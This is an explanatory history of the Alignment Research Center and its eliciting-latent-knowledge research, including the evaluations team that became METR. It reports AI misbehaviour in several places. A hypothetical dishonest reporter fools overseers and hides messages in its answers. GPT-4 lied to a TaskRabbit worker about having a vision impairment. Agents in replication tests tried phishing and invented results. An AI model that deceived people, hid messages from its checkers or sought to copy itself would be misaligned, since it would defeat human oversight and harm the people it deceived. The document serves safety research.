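# The Alignment Research Center, 2021 to 2026: its history and its work on eliciting latent knowledge

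## What was the Alignment Research Center founded to do?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Paul Christiano, an American computer scientist, founded it in April 2021 to work on the theory of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. In December 2021 ARC published its first report, which set out the problem of how to get an AI system to report honestly what it has worked out about the world. ARC called this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ARC later also ran a team that tested AI models for dangerous capabilities. In 2023 that team became a separate organisation, METR. Christiano left for a US government post in 2024 and came back to run ARC in August 2026.

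### Intent alignment

Christiano uses the word "alignment" in a narrow sense. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is intent aligned if it is trying to do what its users want it to do. In an example he gave in 2018, an assistant buys apples because he thinks his employer likes them, when she prefers oranges. The assistant has made a mistake, but he is still aligned because he was trying to get her what she wanted. Better information would make him a better assistant, but not a more aligned one. Christiano worries instead about a system that understands the situation perfectly well but is working towards something else.

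The definition leaves open which human wishes are good and how competent the AI has to be. Some researchers objected that it draws attention away from urgent problems, such as protecting people's values from manipulation by AI. Christiano answered that these are different problems, that people can reasonably disagree about which matters more, and that the one he defined needs its own name. He also admitted that nobody has a precise account of what "trying" means for a machine.

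The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says on its website that its goal is to train powerful models to be helpful and honest. Its research programme came from the goal of making models honest.

### Christiano before ARC

Christiano studied mathematics at MIT and earned a PhD in statistical learning theory at Berkeley in 2017. That year he joined OpenAI, where he came to lead the language model alignment team. His best-known work there is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rank a model's responses, and developers train a second model to predict those rankings. They then train the first model to produce responses that the second would rate highly, so nobody has to write down what a good response is. TIME, which interviewed him in September 2023, called Christiano one of the technique's principal architects, and the Dwarkesh Podcast credited him with leading its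 invention. By his own account, earlier researchers had worked on learning goals from people, mostly in simpler settings. His first project at OpenAI applied the idea to simulated robots and games, and language models came next.

RLHF trains a system to produce what people rate highly, but people can rate only what they can see and understand. This weakness matters to all of ARC's later work.

Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021. A few months later he took questions online for two days. In *AMA* (short for "ask me anything"), he wrote that he had left mainly to do more conceptual and theoretical work, and that he would probably have gone sooner if a colleague's departure had not left him managing the alignment team. Several of the people he talked to most at OpenAI were also leaving around then, and some of them went on to found Anthropic. He gave TIME much the same account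 more than two years later, and added as a minor motive that he thought it useful for policy to have people outside the companies whom others would not see as partisans of a lab.

Christiano did not leave OpenAI over the value of practical work, and in the same session he still recommended the company to people who wanted to do applied alignment. He thought things could go badly if alignment turned out to be manageable but developers did a poor job of it when it counted, and that strong applied teams were the best protection against that.

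### The announcement of April 2021

On 26 April 2021, Christiano wrote in *Announcing the Alignment Research Center* (paulfchristiano, 2021) that he was now working full-time on a new nonprofit focused on intent alignment research. He was its only staff member. He planned to build a small team that worked productively on theory, and he had not yet decided how to hire it. He saw a good chance of big improvements in alignment within a few years, and a good chance that leading AI companies would put them into practice.

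Theory was the first stage. Over the medium term, "maybe starting quite soon", he expected to implement and study the techniques that came out of the theory, help companies adopt them, and work on forecasting and strategy. He did not mention government policy or testing companies' models for dangerous capabilities, the work that made ARC widely known two years later. The slightly longer plan on ARC's website lists "ML deployment policy" among the things ARC is likely to work on in the long run.

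In the question session that week, Christiano said he wanted ARC's theoretical work to lead to an algorithm that worked well in practice and that companies could adopt straight away. ARC would publish it, talk to people at the companies and advise outsiders who were pressing the companies to take alignment seriously. If the companies were slow to respond, researchers would at least have a concrete proposal to argue for. He guessed that he would hire about two researchers in 2021 and that, if things went well, the staff would double every year or two for a while.

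ARC grew more slowly than that at first. According to *ARC is hiring!*, its notice for a hiring round in early 2022, its research staff were Christiano and Mark Xu, and it wanted to hire one or two more researchers.

### The vault and the cameras

By then ARC had published *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the report that gave it a research programme. The report describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and is full of sensors and machinery. An AI system operates the building using a predictor, a model that takes in what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show next. People judge the predicted videos, and another model learns to predict their judgements. The system then searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted video people would like best, and carries it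 out. This method adds a search over sequences of actions to learning from human feedback. Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow.

Now suppose the search finds a sequence in which the diamond disappears but a tampered camera still shows it in place. People would approve of the predicted video, so the system may well choose that sequence. But to predict correctly what the camera will show, the predictor must somehow have taken the tampering into account. In that sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge, meaning that the system has worked it out but has no reason to report it.

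More cameras would help, and "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" supports adding them, but it argues against depending on them because a capable enough system might find plans that fool every camera at once. It would also be odd for the owners to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

The developers would therefore rather ask the system. They add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They start training the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy and people can label every case correctly. They hope the reporter will keep giving honest answers in cases that people cannot follow.

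To see how this might go wrong, Christiano and colleagues assume that the AI and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Given some observations, one can use the net to calculate how likely each possible state of the other variables is. The two nets have different variables. The AI's might record what occupies each point in space, while the human's has something like "where the diamond is", with "inside the vault" as one possible value. Two quite different reporters could come out of the training:

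- The direct translator reads the AI's variables and converts them into the human's. It finds the point where the diamond is, checks whether that point lies inside the vault, and answers accordingly.
- The human simulator takes only the video and the list of actions, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

The training labels cannot separate the human simulator from the direct translator. Each label is the answer a person gives after seeing the video and the actions. The human simulator computes that answer, so it matches every label. The direct translator reports what the predictor has inferred, which agrees with the person's answer in the easy cases, so it matches every label too. If people mislabel a few cases, the human simulator copies their mistakes, and the direct translator has a slightly higher training error.

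The two reporters disagree only when the system finds a plan that fools people, and in those cases nobody has a correct label to train on. If the camera shows a diamond, a person would say the diamond is there, so the human simulator says so too.

This argument is theoretical. Christiano and colleagues ran no experiment, and they write that it is not obvious which of the two reporters training would produce. Honest translation might even be the more natural outcome, since the predictor already models the scene. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for outside ideas soon after the report, ARC conceded that such situations may or may not come up in practice. But the same gap exists whenever people train a system on their own judgements and then use it where their judgement fails. The rest of the report tries to close the gap with better data and with penalties that favour the honest reporter,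 but Christiano and colleagues could imagine cases where each strategy fails.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" limits the problem to keep it tractable. A failure counts only if the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer about something concrete, and has the information needed to answer correctly. ARC has no formal definition of "knowledge" and does not expect one until someone solves the problem, so for now it relies on cases where hardly anyone would dispute that the model knew. A solution must also produce an honest model that takes roughly as much computation to train and run as the original and does the original job about as well. Otherwise, one could perhaps solve the problem by using far more computation to interpret a model than to build it, but a developer under competitive pressure would not use such a method.

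ELK is much narrower than alignment as a whole. It leaves aside, for example, how to describe human values and what incentives a powerful optimiser has. Christiano and colleagues nonetheless suspected that it contains most of the difficulty of alignment. They also thought that honest answers to simple questions might be enough for safety, because people who can reliably find out whether they are safe can leave the harder questions about what they want until later.

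### The worst-case method

ARC rejected the reporter trained on easy cases instead of trying it out, because its rule is to reject a training method as soon as someone can describe a plausible way it would fail. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it might go wrong and the bad model that might result. The builder must then show that the situation makes no sense or propose a new method. The process ends when nobody can describe a plausible way for a method to fail, which makes it ready for testing, or when a case defeats every method anyone can think of.

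The failure must be coherent but need not be likely. In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano described a story in which an AI learns to simulate the world atom by atom, in a way that gives people no way to identify the things they care about. He noticed that the story was impossible as told, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. He changed the story so that the AI uses a coarser model that is still alien to people, decided that the problem remained, and went back to looking for a better algorithm.

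ARC set such a strict standard because it feared that a method might work for AI systems of roughly human ability but stop working soon afterwards, perhaps too fast for anyone to develop a replacement. Experiments on today's weaker models might give little warning. A method that works whatever the model has learned would not have this problem.

ARC says on its website that its approach lets researchers consider many ideas quickly and rule out most algorithms on paper without building them, but that it "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models". This is a serious drawback, because real neural networks might reliably become direct translators when trained on easy questions, owing to how they learn. The simplest method would then be good enough, and ARC would have rejected it in the first round. Christiano and colleagues knew that many optimists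 expected something like this. They replied that nobody should have to rely on it, and that even a failed search for a worst-case solution would show experimenters what to watch for.

In *My research methodology*, Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy that survives the game at 25 to 50 per cent. In the question session he said it was about even, and added that most people around him thought it much less likely. The ELK report gives his estimates as 50 per cent for a worst-case solution to that problem and 25 per cent for enough progress within a year to change the whole picture. He also thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and only empirical work would matter. He therefore wanted theory and experiment to go on in parallel, which helps explain why a theorist's founding post already included plans for practical work.

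### Timeline

- April 2021: Christiano announces ARC, with himself as its only researcher.
- December 2021: ARC publishes *Eliciting latent knowledge*.
- Early 2022: ARC offers prizes for outside proposals on the problem.
- 2022: Beth Barnes joins from OpenAI and starts the evaluations team, ARC Evals.
- November 2022: ARC publishes *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, on reasoned estimates that fall short of proof.
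- March 2023: OpenAI reports that ARC tested its model GPT-4 for power-seeking behaviour.
- December 2023: ARC Evals becomes an independent nonprofit, METR.
- April 2024: The US government names Christiano head of AI safety at its AI Safety Institute.
- 2025: The academic conferences ITCS and ICLR feature ARC's work, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Researcher (expression of interest)*.
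- August 2026: Christiano returns to ARC as executive director.
- September 2026: Christiano joins the board of the OpenAI Foundation while still running ARC.

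## What did ARC achieve on latent knowledge in its first year?

In July 2021, three months after founding ARC, Christiano proposed an experiment on whether honesty generalises. Researchers would train a model to answer honestly on questions where people could check its answers, then test whether it stayed honest on questions where they could not. By December he was working on the same problem theoretically with Mark Xu and with Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. Their report first considers training a reporter on easy cases in the hope that it will stay honest on hard ones. It sets this aside because a human simulator would fit the training labels as well as a direct translator.

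Christiano had earlier worried most that the reporter would reuse the predictor's own model of human behaviour. He and his colleagues moved away from that version of the problem because a reporter can also build a model of a person from scratch, so preventing this reuse would not be enough. In the rest of their report, they try first to improve the training data and then to penalise the dishonest reporter.

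### Better training data

The first remedy they consider is to have a trusted person run the vault's machinery and try to fool the people watching the video. The operator, who knows what really happened, supplies the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that they were exploited and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that copies the observer now gets the answer wrong, and the direct translator gets it right.

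This does not rule out a different bad reporter, one that simulates an ideally thorough observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. Such a reporter agrees with every label the operator can give. It goes wrong only when the AI exploits something no human knows, such as a fact about transistors that lets harmless-looking activity corrupt the computer's memory. No operator could have planned that attack, so the training data contain no deliberate example of it.

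The next idea is to have AI systems help people understand more. Assistants could run experiments and explain new science to the operator, who could then plan and label subtler attacks. Researchers have proposed training such assistants safely through debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, or amplification, which breaks a hard task into pieces small enough for people to check. Nobody had worked these methods out in full, but Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that they work. Christiano, who had spent some time looking for obstacles to the methods, thought the most severe difficulties would remain even if they worked.

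Their counterexample is that people may need more computing than the predictor to learn the same things. The predictor learned about the world through gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network, which makes a great many small adjustments whether or not anyone can follow them. People and their assistants learn in steps that people understand. Christiano and colleagues compared a future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The model that explains could well take far more computing to train. Within ARC's limit on computing, the operator may therefore end up knowing less than the predictor. A reporter that simulates the best-informed person possible within that limit would then pass every test and still miss some tampering. They conceded that someone might yet show that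 people can learn anything gradient descent can learn, which would defeat the counterexample.

A speculative technique called imitative generalisation tries to avoid the extra overhead. It searches through possible changes to a person's beliefs for the one that would best let them predict the data. In the worst case, though, the best change replaces "diamond" and "robber" with variables that nobody recognises. The person could then predict what the camera will show but couldn't tell whether the diamond is in the room. Christiano and colleagues call the task of matching the AI's variables to familiar human ones ontology identification, and most of their report is about it.

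ARC's researchers did not think this left them stuck. If aliens gave people the program that simulates our universe, along with the part that turns it into video, those people might locate themselves in the simulation within a few years, even though working out its rules by ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands. But nobody could yet describe how they would know they had found the right match.

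### Penalising the dishonest reporter

If the data cannot separate the two reporters, developers might still favor the honest one in training by penalizing some feature of the other. Complexity was an obvious candidate, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, whereas the direct translator only has to translate the AI's variables into human ones. But the complexity of that translation depends on how the AI represents the world. The translation for "person" may be short if the predictor uses solid objects, but it gets longer with molecules, and longer still with atoms or fields. The human simulator stays the same size, so for a large enough predictor, the penalty falls more heavily on the direct translator.

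Christiano and colleagues worked through a precise case of this using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The imaginary people in their example see only the number of live cells in each large block, and they think in terms of objects, such as a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally. The direct translator has to store the exact cell pattern of every object, while the human simulator only has to store how the objects behave. As the objects get bigger, the patterns can take more space to store than the behaviour.

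A penalty on computing time is more promising. To answer even one question, the human simulator has to reason from the video to everything a person would conclude. The direct translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out, and this advantage might grow as AI systems get bigger. But the training questions may be too easy. If reproducing a person's reasoning about them takes little computing, the simulator's computing time stays fixed, while the direct translator's lookups get slower as the predictor grows. Harder questions do not necessarily help, since both reporters might fail on an encrypted message, for example. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some clever dataset would give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

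ARC also considered penalizing the reporter for how much of the predictor's computation it uses. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which comes at the very end of that computation. The direct translator can stop earlier, as soon as the predictor has computed that a robber takes the diamond. The difficulty is a careful robber who first rigs the camera to go on showing the diamond whatever happens, and who will steal it only if he can do so unnoticed. Once he has rigged the camera, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but still uncertain whether he will steal it. A reporter that answers "safe" at that point uses less of the computation, so the penalty favours it.

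The most elaborate proposal compares the reporter's answers across many situations, and the report's appendix illustrates this with numbers. In the example, the vault stops a robber 1 per cent of the time and tampers with the camera 1 per cent of the time, so the diamond appears safe in about 2 per cent of cases. Some plans have a feature that people can see but consider unimportant, such as repeated access to one location in the computer's memory. The predictor has learned that plans with this feature involve tampering 49 per cent of the time.

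Among these plans, the diamond appears safe about half the time. The human simulator treats tampering and a successful defence as equally good explanations, so it assigns 25 per cent to each and almost never reports both. The direct translator assigns 49 per cent to tampering and 1 per cent to a successful defence, and treats the two as independent. Over many plans, the human simulator's answers would show a negative correlation between tampering and successful defence that has no cause in the world itself, and training could penalise that correlation.

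A reporter could cheat here too. It could start from human simulation, look for correlations that would expose it, and adjust its answers to remove them. The right adjustments depend on where people's beliefs are wrong, and finding that out seems to require running the huge predictor over and over. But an intermediate model, twice the size of the human one, might reveal enough of the same errors. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human model, cheating with the intermediate model takes much less computation than translating honestly. Christiano and colleagues described their argument against consistency checks as very far from watertight, and thought it quite possible that some other check would give honesty a large advantage.

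### What the report left unsolved

None of the strategies in the report works in the worst case, but the work changed how ARC saw the problem. ARC first thought the hard part was finding any penalty that favors the direct translator. Several of its ideas seemed to do this in the simplest version of the problem, and ARC was no longer sure whether one fundamental obstacle or a collection of technical ones caused the failures.

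Christiano and colleagues also did not know how much of ELK they had covered, and could not say whether ontology identification made up 50 per cent or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty. Their examples assume a predictor that reasons from one fixed model of the world. A real system might train a smaller model while working on a question, and that inner model would hold latent knowledge that the report's methods probably could not elicit. The system might also contain a planner with its own aims. Christiano and colleagues group such cases under learned optimisation, for which they had only preliminary ideas.

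ARC also described what it would do if given a powerful system with too little time to prepare. It would train many reporters on different data and with different penalties, and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. ARC thought this might work in practice for ontology identification but would almost certainly fail for large enough models with learned optimisation.

*ARC's first technical report*, the notice that accompanied the report's publication, gives the main contribution as a set of possible approaches and a more precise account of the difficulty. ARC did not claim to have discovered the problem. The report itself acknowledges that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older alignment nonprofit, were interested in ontology identification long before ARC was.

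### The ELK prize

In January and February 2022 ARC offered outsiders prizes for strategies it had missed. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, people could enter several ideas, but ARC promised no separate prize for each. If several people submitted similar ideas, ARC could publish the idea with credit and a counterexample, and later entries had to address that counterexample and all earlier ones. ARC made the awards at its own discretion and admitted that its rules were not fully precise.

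ARC received 30 distinct proposals from 25 people before 14 January and awarded $70,000 for them, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Sam Marks won the largest prize, $20,000. Jacob Hilton, who later led ARC's theory team, won $10,000, and he and Holly Mandel won another $5,000 for a joint proposal. Holden Karnofsky would have received $15,000 but was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board.

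ARC received 197 proposals. It gave 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. *ELK prize results* puts the total at $274,000, which makes the average full prize about $7,800. ARC awarded a prize when it judged that a proposal got past every counterexample published so far. It then came up with new counterexamples, so the winning proposals were harder to break but did not solve the problem. ARC was surprised by how many good entries it received. Some contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

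Most of the entrants on ARC's list of leading proposals took the same general approach, which was to train the reporter to give answers that would be useful to a second AI system, such as one that has to guess the predictor's internal state. Honest answers carry a lot of information in a convenient form, so honesty might be the easiest way to be useful. ARC replied that a reporter could hide messages in its answers. Proposals that let it do this simply by varying its wording earned only an honourable mention. Better proposals limited the reporter to a few possible answers and required them to agree with one another, but it could still encode messages in its answers about facts that the video does not settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. Whether someone has tampered with the camera is also such a fact, so the reporter might use even that answer, the most important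 one, as part of its code. ARC acknowledged that this objection relied on a further pessimistic assumption, so it awarded these entries full prizes.

Marks is the only person listed for proposing that the reporter's answers should change smoothly. A robber might put up a screen showing a picture of the diamond, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of the video. Hardly anything changes between the ninth attempt and the tenth, including the direct translator's answers, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". One could penalise such jumps, but that requires a measure of how much the world has changed, and the natural one is the change in the predictor's internal state. ARC pointed out that a predictor might store its beliefs as sentences, where inserting the word "not"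 barely changes the state but greatly changes the world it describes.

Another idea matches a common hope among machine learning researchers that a model that starts out honest will stay honest because each update is small. Beth Barnes, who later started ARC's evaluations team, proposed it with Nate Thomas, and others had the same idea. Developers would train a series of increasingly strong predictors, each with its own reporter, and keep the changes from one reporter to the next simple. ARC replied that a predictor may at some point acquire an entirely new way of predicting that has little weight at first. Learning to translate the new part honestly could then be harder than adding a human simulator for it, leaving a reporter that is honest about some of the predictor's latent knowledge and dishonest about the rest.

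ARC also answered these proposals:

- Hilton and others wanted to limit how much of the predictor's internal state the reporter could use. ARC answered with a variant of the careful robber: a smaller part of the state is sometimes enough to tell what people will believe than to tell what is true.
- Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer suggested compressing the predictor's state, so that it would still answer questions but no longer reveal what a person would think. The shortest summary might keep only a person's conclusions. ARC was not sure that a reporter could compute such a summary, and thought the proposal did make a bad reporter's job harder.
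- Abram Demski proposed altering the predictor's state until the reporter changed one answer, letting the rest of the computation run on and asking people whether the new set of answers made sense. A reporter could watch one spot in the state, read any change there as an instruction to describe an imaginary case, and then describe what a person would expect in that case.

The Long-Term Future Fund awarded $72,000 in July 2022 for a research and networking retreat for the contest's winners, according to its *April 2023* (2023) list of grants.

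### Objections

Many critics accepted the argument about the two reporters but doubted that it mattered. One group thought the world might never need to question a superhuman predictor, because people could train only weaker systems, check their work with methods such as debate, and hand the rest of the alignment problem to them. Christiano and colleagues considered this a serious hope. They argued that a clear understanding of where ELK fails would still let people judge how far to trust debate, and that someone would eventually have to do the remaining work.

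The Bayes net also seemed open to criticism, since no neural network is a tidy diagram of variables and arrows. ARC answered that a method that works for realistic systems has no obvious reason to fail on a simple one, so a failure on the simple one is a bad sign. It expected the messiness of real systems to make honest reporting harder, if it made any difference. *Prizes for ELK proposals* adds that ARC also tested its ideas on other kinds of reasoning, such as deduction from premises that a neural network generates. This is a reasonable defence of using the counterexamples as tests, but it doesn't show how often real training would produce a human simulator.

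Demski raised a problem for the worst-case standard. If the direct translator can be arbitrarily complicated, no training process can be sure of finding it in a reasonable time, so one would first have to prove an upper limit on its complexity for a given predictor. ARC's side replied that only what the predictor actually uses to make good predictions should count as knowledge. This gave some hope, but no proof, that the direct translator need not be much more complex than the predictor and the human model together. It also made the argument depend more on the definition of knowledge, which ARC had left informal.

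The report gives criteria for judging whether an AI knows a particular fact. For example, some feature of the AI's computation should reliably track the fact, and this tracking should partly explain why the AI predicts well. ARC left the final decision to human judgement.

Christiano and colleagues also did not require an honest reporter to expose subtle manipulation, such as an advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer to make someone devote himself to paperclips five years later. They hoped to catch such manipulation by having the AI predict what the same person would come to want after seeing other advertisements he might have seen. If he rejected the paperclips in almost all of those futures, the one in which he embraced them would be suspect. They called this their best guess and said it needed much more work.

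In July 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI questioned whether ELK addressed the core of alignment. Among other things, he argued that an AI's sudden gains in ability might not come from gradient descent, much as humanity's technical knowledge accumulated in its culture, not its genes. Christiano replied that Soares was probably playing a similar game of strategies and counterexamples less formally and had made a mistake somewhere, though he could not be sure because MIRI did its thinking in private. Soares's point about gradient descent does bear on a gap in ARC's ELK report, because knowledge that a system builds up while it runs is close to the inner-model case, for which ARC had only preliminary ideas.

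### Where the problem stood in spring 2022

Christiano and colleagues had said in December that they were optimistic about making significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard. After the contest, ARC had a precisely stated problem and more counterexamples, but it still had no strategy that handled them.

The lead that probably excited Christiano and colleagues most, though it was also one of the vaguest, was to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent with each other. People expect a diamond that is in the room at one minute to be there a minute later, and both the direct translator and the human simulator give answers that fit this expectation. The direct translator's answers fit because the predictor itself contains the link, perhaps as a strong connection between two neurons. The human simulator's answers fit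 because it searches for a story that a person would find consistent. Tracing the reason for the fit would distinguish the two, and that reason would be hard for a dishonest reporter to fake. Christiano and colleagues admitted that they had no good answer to what a "reason" is in a neural network, and the theory team went on to work on that question.

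## Why did ARC's evaluations team become a separate organisation?

In 2022, while ARC's theory team was still looking for a way to make models honest, Beth Barnes joined from OpenAI, where she had worked on alignment. She started a project to find out whether existing language models could do dangerous things. Christiano had expected ARC's practical work to grow out of its theory, but Barnes's project did not use the theory.

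### Why a theory group began testing models

Barnes wanted AI companies to promise, for example, that once a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, they would train nothing larger until they had met a certain safety standard. Holding a company to that promise would require a way to measure the ability. The team also wanted to get better at forecasting by using one generation of models to predict what the next could do, then checking the prediction.

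The team worried most about models' ability to gain power. A model might do this by getting a copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained neural network), earning money and renting servers to run more copies of itself. The team hoped to find either a clear obstacle that stopped current models or a demonstration that would show people they were underestimating those models.

In *Help ARC evaluate capabilities of current language models (still need people)*, Barnes (2022) advertised for three to ten contractors at $50 an hour, in addition to the three or four contractors and interns she already had. The work resembled a text-based game in which a model tried to make money and copy itself, while a person simulated the outside world and judged the model's actions. Contractors also looked for steps that any attempt to gain power would require and that current models could not do,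 however much help they had. They then tried to argue that a model could get around those steps. This resembles ARC's builder-breaker game, except that Barnes's team could check its arguments against a real model.

Barnes reported to Christiano, and Holden Karnofsky of ARC's board advised the project, but the team had little contact with ARC's other work and didn't need much. Latent knowledge is a problem when people cannot check what a model tells them, and Barnes's team could check directly whether a model had set up a server or made a payment. The team expected to test for deception later, and would probably have run into the latent knowledge problem then.

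### The tests of GPT-4 and Claude

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave ARC early access to several versions. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's document on the model's risks, says the company wanted outside experts to assess power-seeking. ARC looked at one form of it, whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. It connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and pass tasks to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, given a cloud server, a little money and an account with a language model service, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust.

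ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at this. It had also tried them on separate tasks, such as deceiving a particular person by email, installing another language model on a new server, and hiring people for small jobs through the website TaskRabbit.

In one exchange that became famous, the model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, and the worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the answer. OpenAI published the exchange as an illustration, and the team later said it had drawn more attention than they expected.

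According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers had given GPT-4 TaskRabbit credentials and explicitly suggested hiring a worker. Many people took the story to mean that the model itself came up with the idea of hiring a human to get past a security check. The lie still matters because the model's written reasoning shows it choosing to deceive someone to finish a task. But the episode is poor evidence that GPT-4 could plan such a thing alone, and ARC found overall that it could not carry out the larger plan.

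ARC's finding also has limits, and OpenAI listed the main ones. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further, for example on the tasks in question) and did not have the final version. The released GPT-4 could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better, and weaknesses in these areas had held the earlier versions back. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the risk. It described the results as preliminary, both there and in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and released the model before those tests had been done.

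ARC had also tested Anthropic's model, Claude. On 17 March 2023 it published more information about both sets of tests in *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts*, concluding that the versions of GPT-4 and Claude it had tested did not seem able to replicate on their own and become hard to shut down.

### The August 2023 report

Five months later the team published its first full report. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, called the ability they were testing for "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA). A system has it to the extent that it can do all of these things without help:

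- make money, for example by freelance work or crime;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install its own weights and supporting software on new machines, and improve itself;
- notice when a strategy is failing and try another.

The definition does not require a system to escape from its developer, because someone might leak or steal the weights and the researchers wanted a threshold that would still help to limit the danger if that happened. They thought the danger would be very hard to limit above the threshold, because they would have to consider what thousands or millions of copies might achieve over several years.

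Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, each a language model joined to a program that carried out its commands and showed it the results. Two used OpenAI's released version of GPT-4, one used a pre-release version, and one used Claude. Each agent tried 12 tasks once, for a total of 48 runs. The easiest task was to find a password in a set of files. The hardest included carrying out an email deception from start to finish and extending the amount of text an open language model could handle.

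The researchers chose tasks they thought were easier than ARA itself. A system that could survive and spread on its own in the real world should manage most or all of them, so an agent that fails most of them is probably a long way from ARA.

The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs and partly completed another 3. All four agents found the password. Two made a phone call through an online service, two found a figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC's most-read articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks. The agents often made plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but failed when something unexpected happened. They repeated failing actions, invented results or misidentified the cause of an error.

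In the phishing test, conducted with a student who had agreed to be the target, the agent took more than a hundred actions. It researched a different person with the same name, made an unconvincing login page, and got stuck while signing up for web hosting. The Claude agent was asked to make sure its own program would always restart after a crash, but it issued a command that would have shut the program down if the real one had been running on that machine.

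People supervised the runs and simulated some of the outside world. They also overrode the models' refusals, because the team wanted to measure what the models could do, including tasks they would refuse. In the email run they did this ten times, for about 6 per cent of the agent's actions.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that casual users were very unlikely to get these models close to autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) without fine-tuning them. They did not extend this conclusion to the next generation, since a model trained with something like 100 times the effective computing power might be capable of ARA. They thought their tests gave little assurance against this unless developers also ran tests during training.

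Kinniment and colleagues found that the released GPT-4 completed two tasks with a simple program around it and four with a more elaborate one. With nearly the same elaborate program, the pre-release version completed only one. OpenAI had said that the training between the two versions made the model more helpful and less harmful, and Kinniment and colleagues suggested that it might also have made the model better at acting alone. The comparison is rough, because the pre-release version could also handle less text and each agent had one attempt at each task. But ARC's March result came from early versions, and by August its own figures suggested that tests of such versions could understate what the released model could do.

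One reader found some of the failures suspiciously easy to fix. He gave ChatGPT a task that involved counting dogs in a picture, passed back only error messages, and got reasonable counts. The team answered that it had never claimed GPT-4 could not do the task, only that its four agents had failed in the runs it reported. Some other agents had solved it or come very close. The reader thought a safety test should ask whether any agent could do the task, given a reasonable number of tries and some help. He had a point, and Kinniment and colleagues wrote that anyone assessing a planned model should consider the most powerful agents that people might build from it. Their report is better read as a trial of a testing method than as a judgment of what GPT-4 can do.

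### Responsible scaling policies

On 26 September 2023 the team published a text on responsible scaling policies (RSPs), which turned Barnes's idea about promises into a proposal for companies. Under such a policy, a developer commits in advance to what it will do if its models reach a given level of dangerous ability, and uses the tests to determine when they have reached it. It might agree not to train larger models until its safety measures are strong enough.

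METR says that the safety frameworks of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon all credit or endorse its work on these policies, and that this work led companies to promise the White House that they would test for self-replication. The second claim is harder to check, because others were also pressing for such tests. But companies did take up the general idea, and by February 2025 METR could list safety policies from at least eight of them, including Microsoft, Meta and xAI.

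A policy of this kind also depends on the quality of its tests. In August the team had written that its tests could not rule out ARA in near-future models, and a month later it recommended policies that would rely on the same general kind of test. Barnes and her colleagues could fairly answer that the policies were a reason to build better tests.

### The separation

The team announced on 19 September 2023 that it planned to leave ARC in the coming months and become an independent organisation. On 4 December it took the name METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. In its *Updates*, METR describes the change as the end of its "incubation period" at ARC. It counts 2023 as its first full year of operation, although it was part of ARC for most of that year.

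Barnes continued to lead the team. In April 2024 Emma Abele, until then METR's president, became executive director and Barnes became head of research. Barnes later returned to leading METR and is now its chief executive.

The testing staff seem to have moved more or less as a group. When Kinniment and colleagues reissued their report after the split, twelve of the thirteen authors listed METR as their affiliation, and Christiano listed ARC. He had been Barnes's manager, but METR was now a separate nonprofit and no longer answered to ARC. He left ARC for the US government the following spring.

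The separation took longer than the change of name. ARC's job board still advertised jobs at "ARC Evals (Now METR)", such as *Generalist Software Engineer, Web Dev and ML focus*, and a form for people interested in working at METR still stated that ARC's nonprofit status made it easier to sponsor visas, so ARC was apparently still the legal employer for a time.

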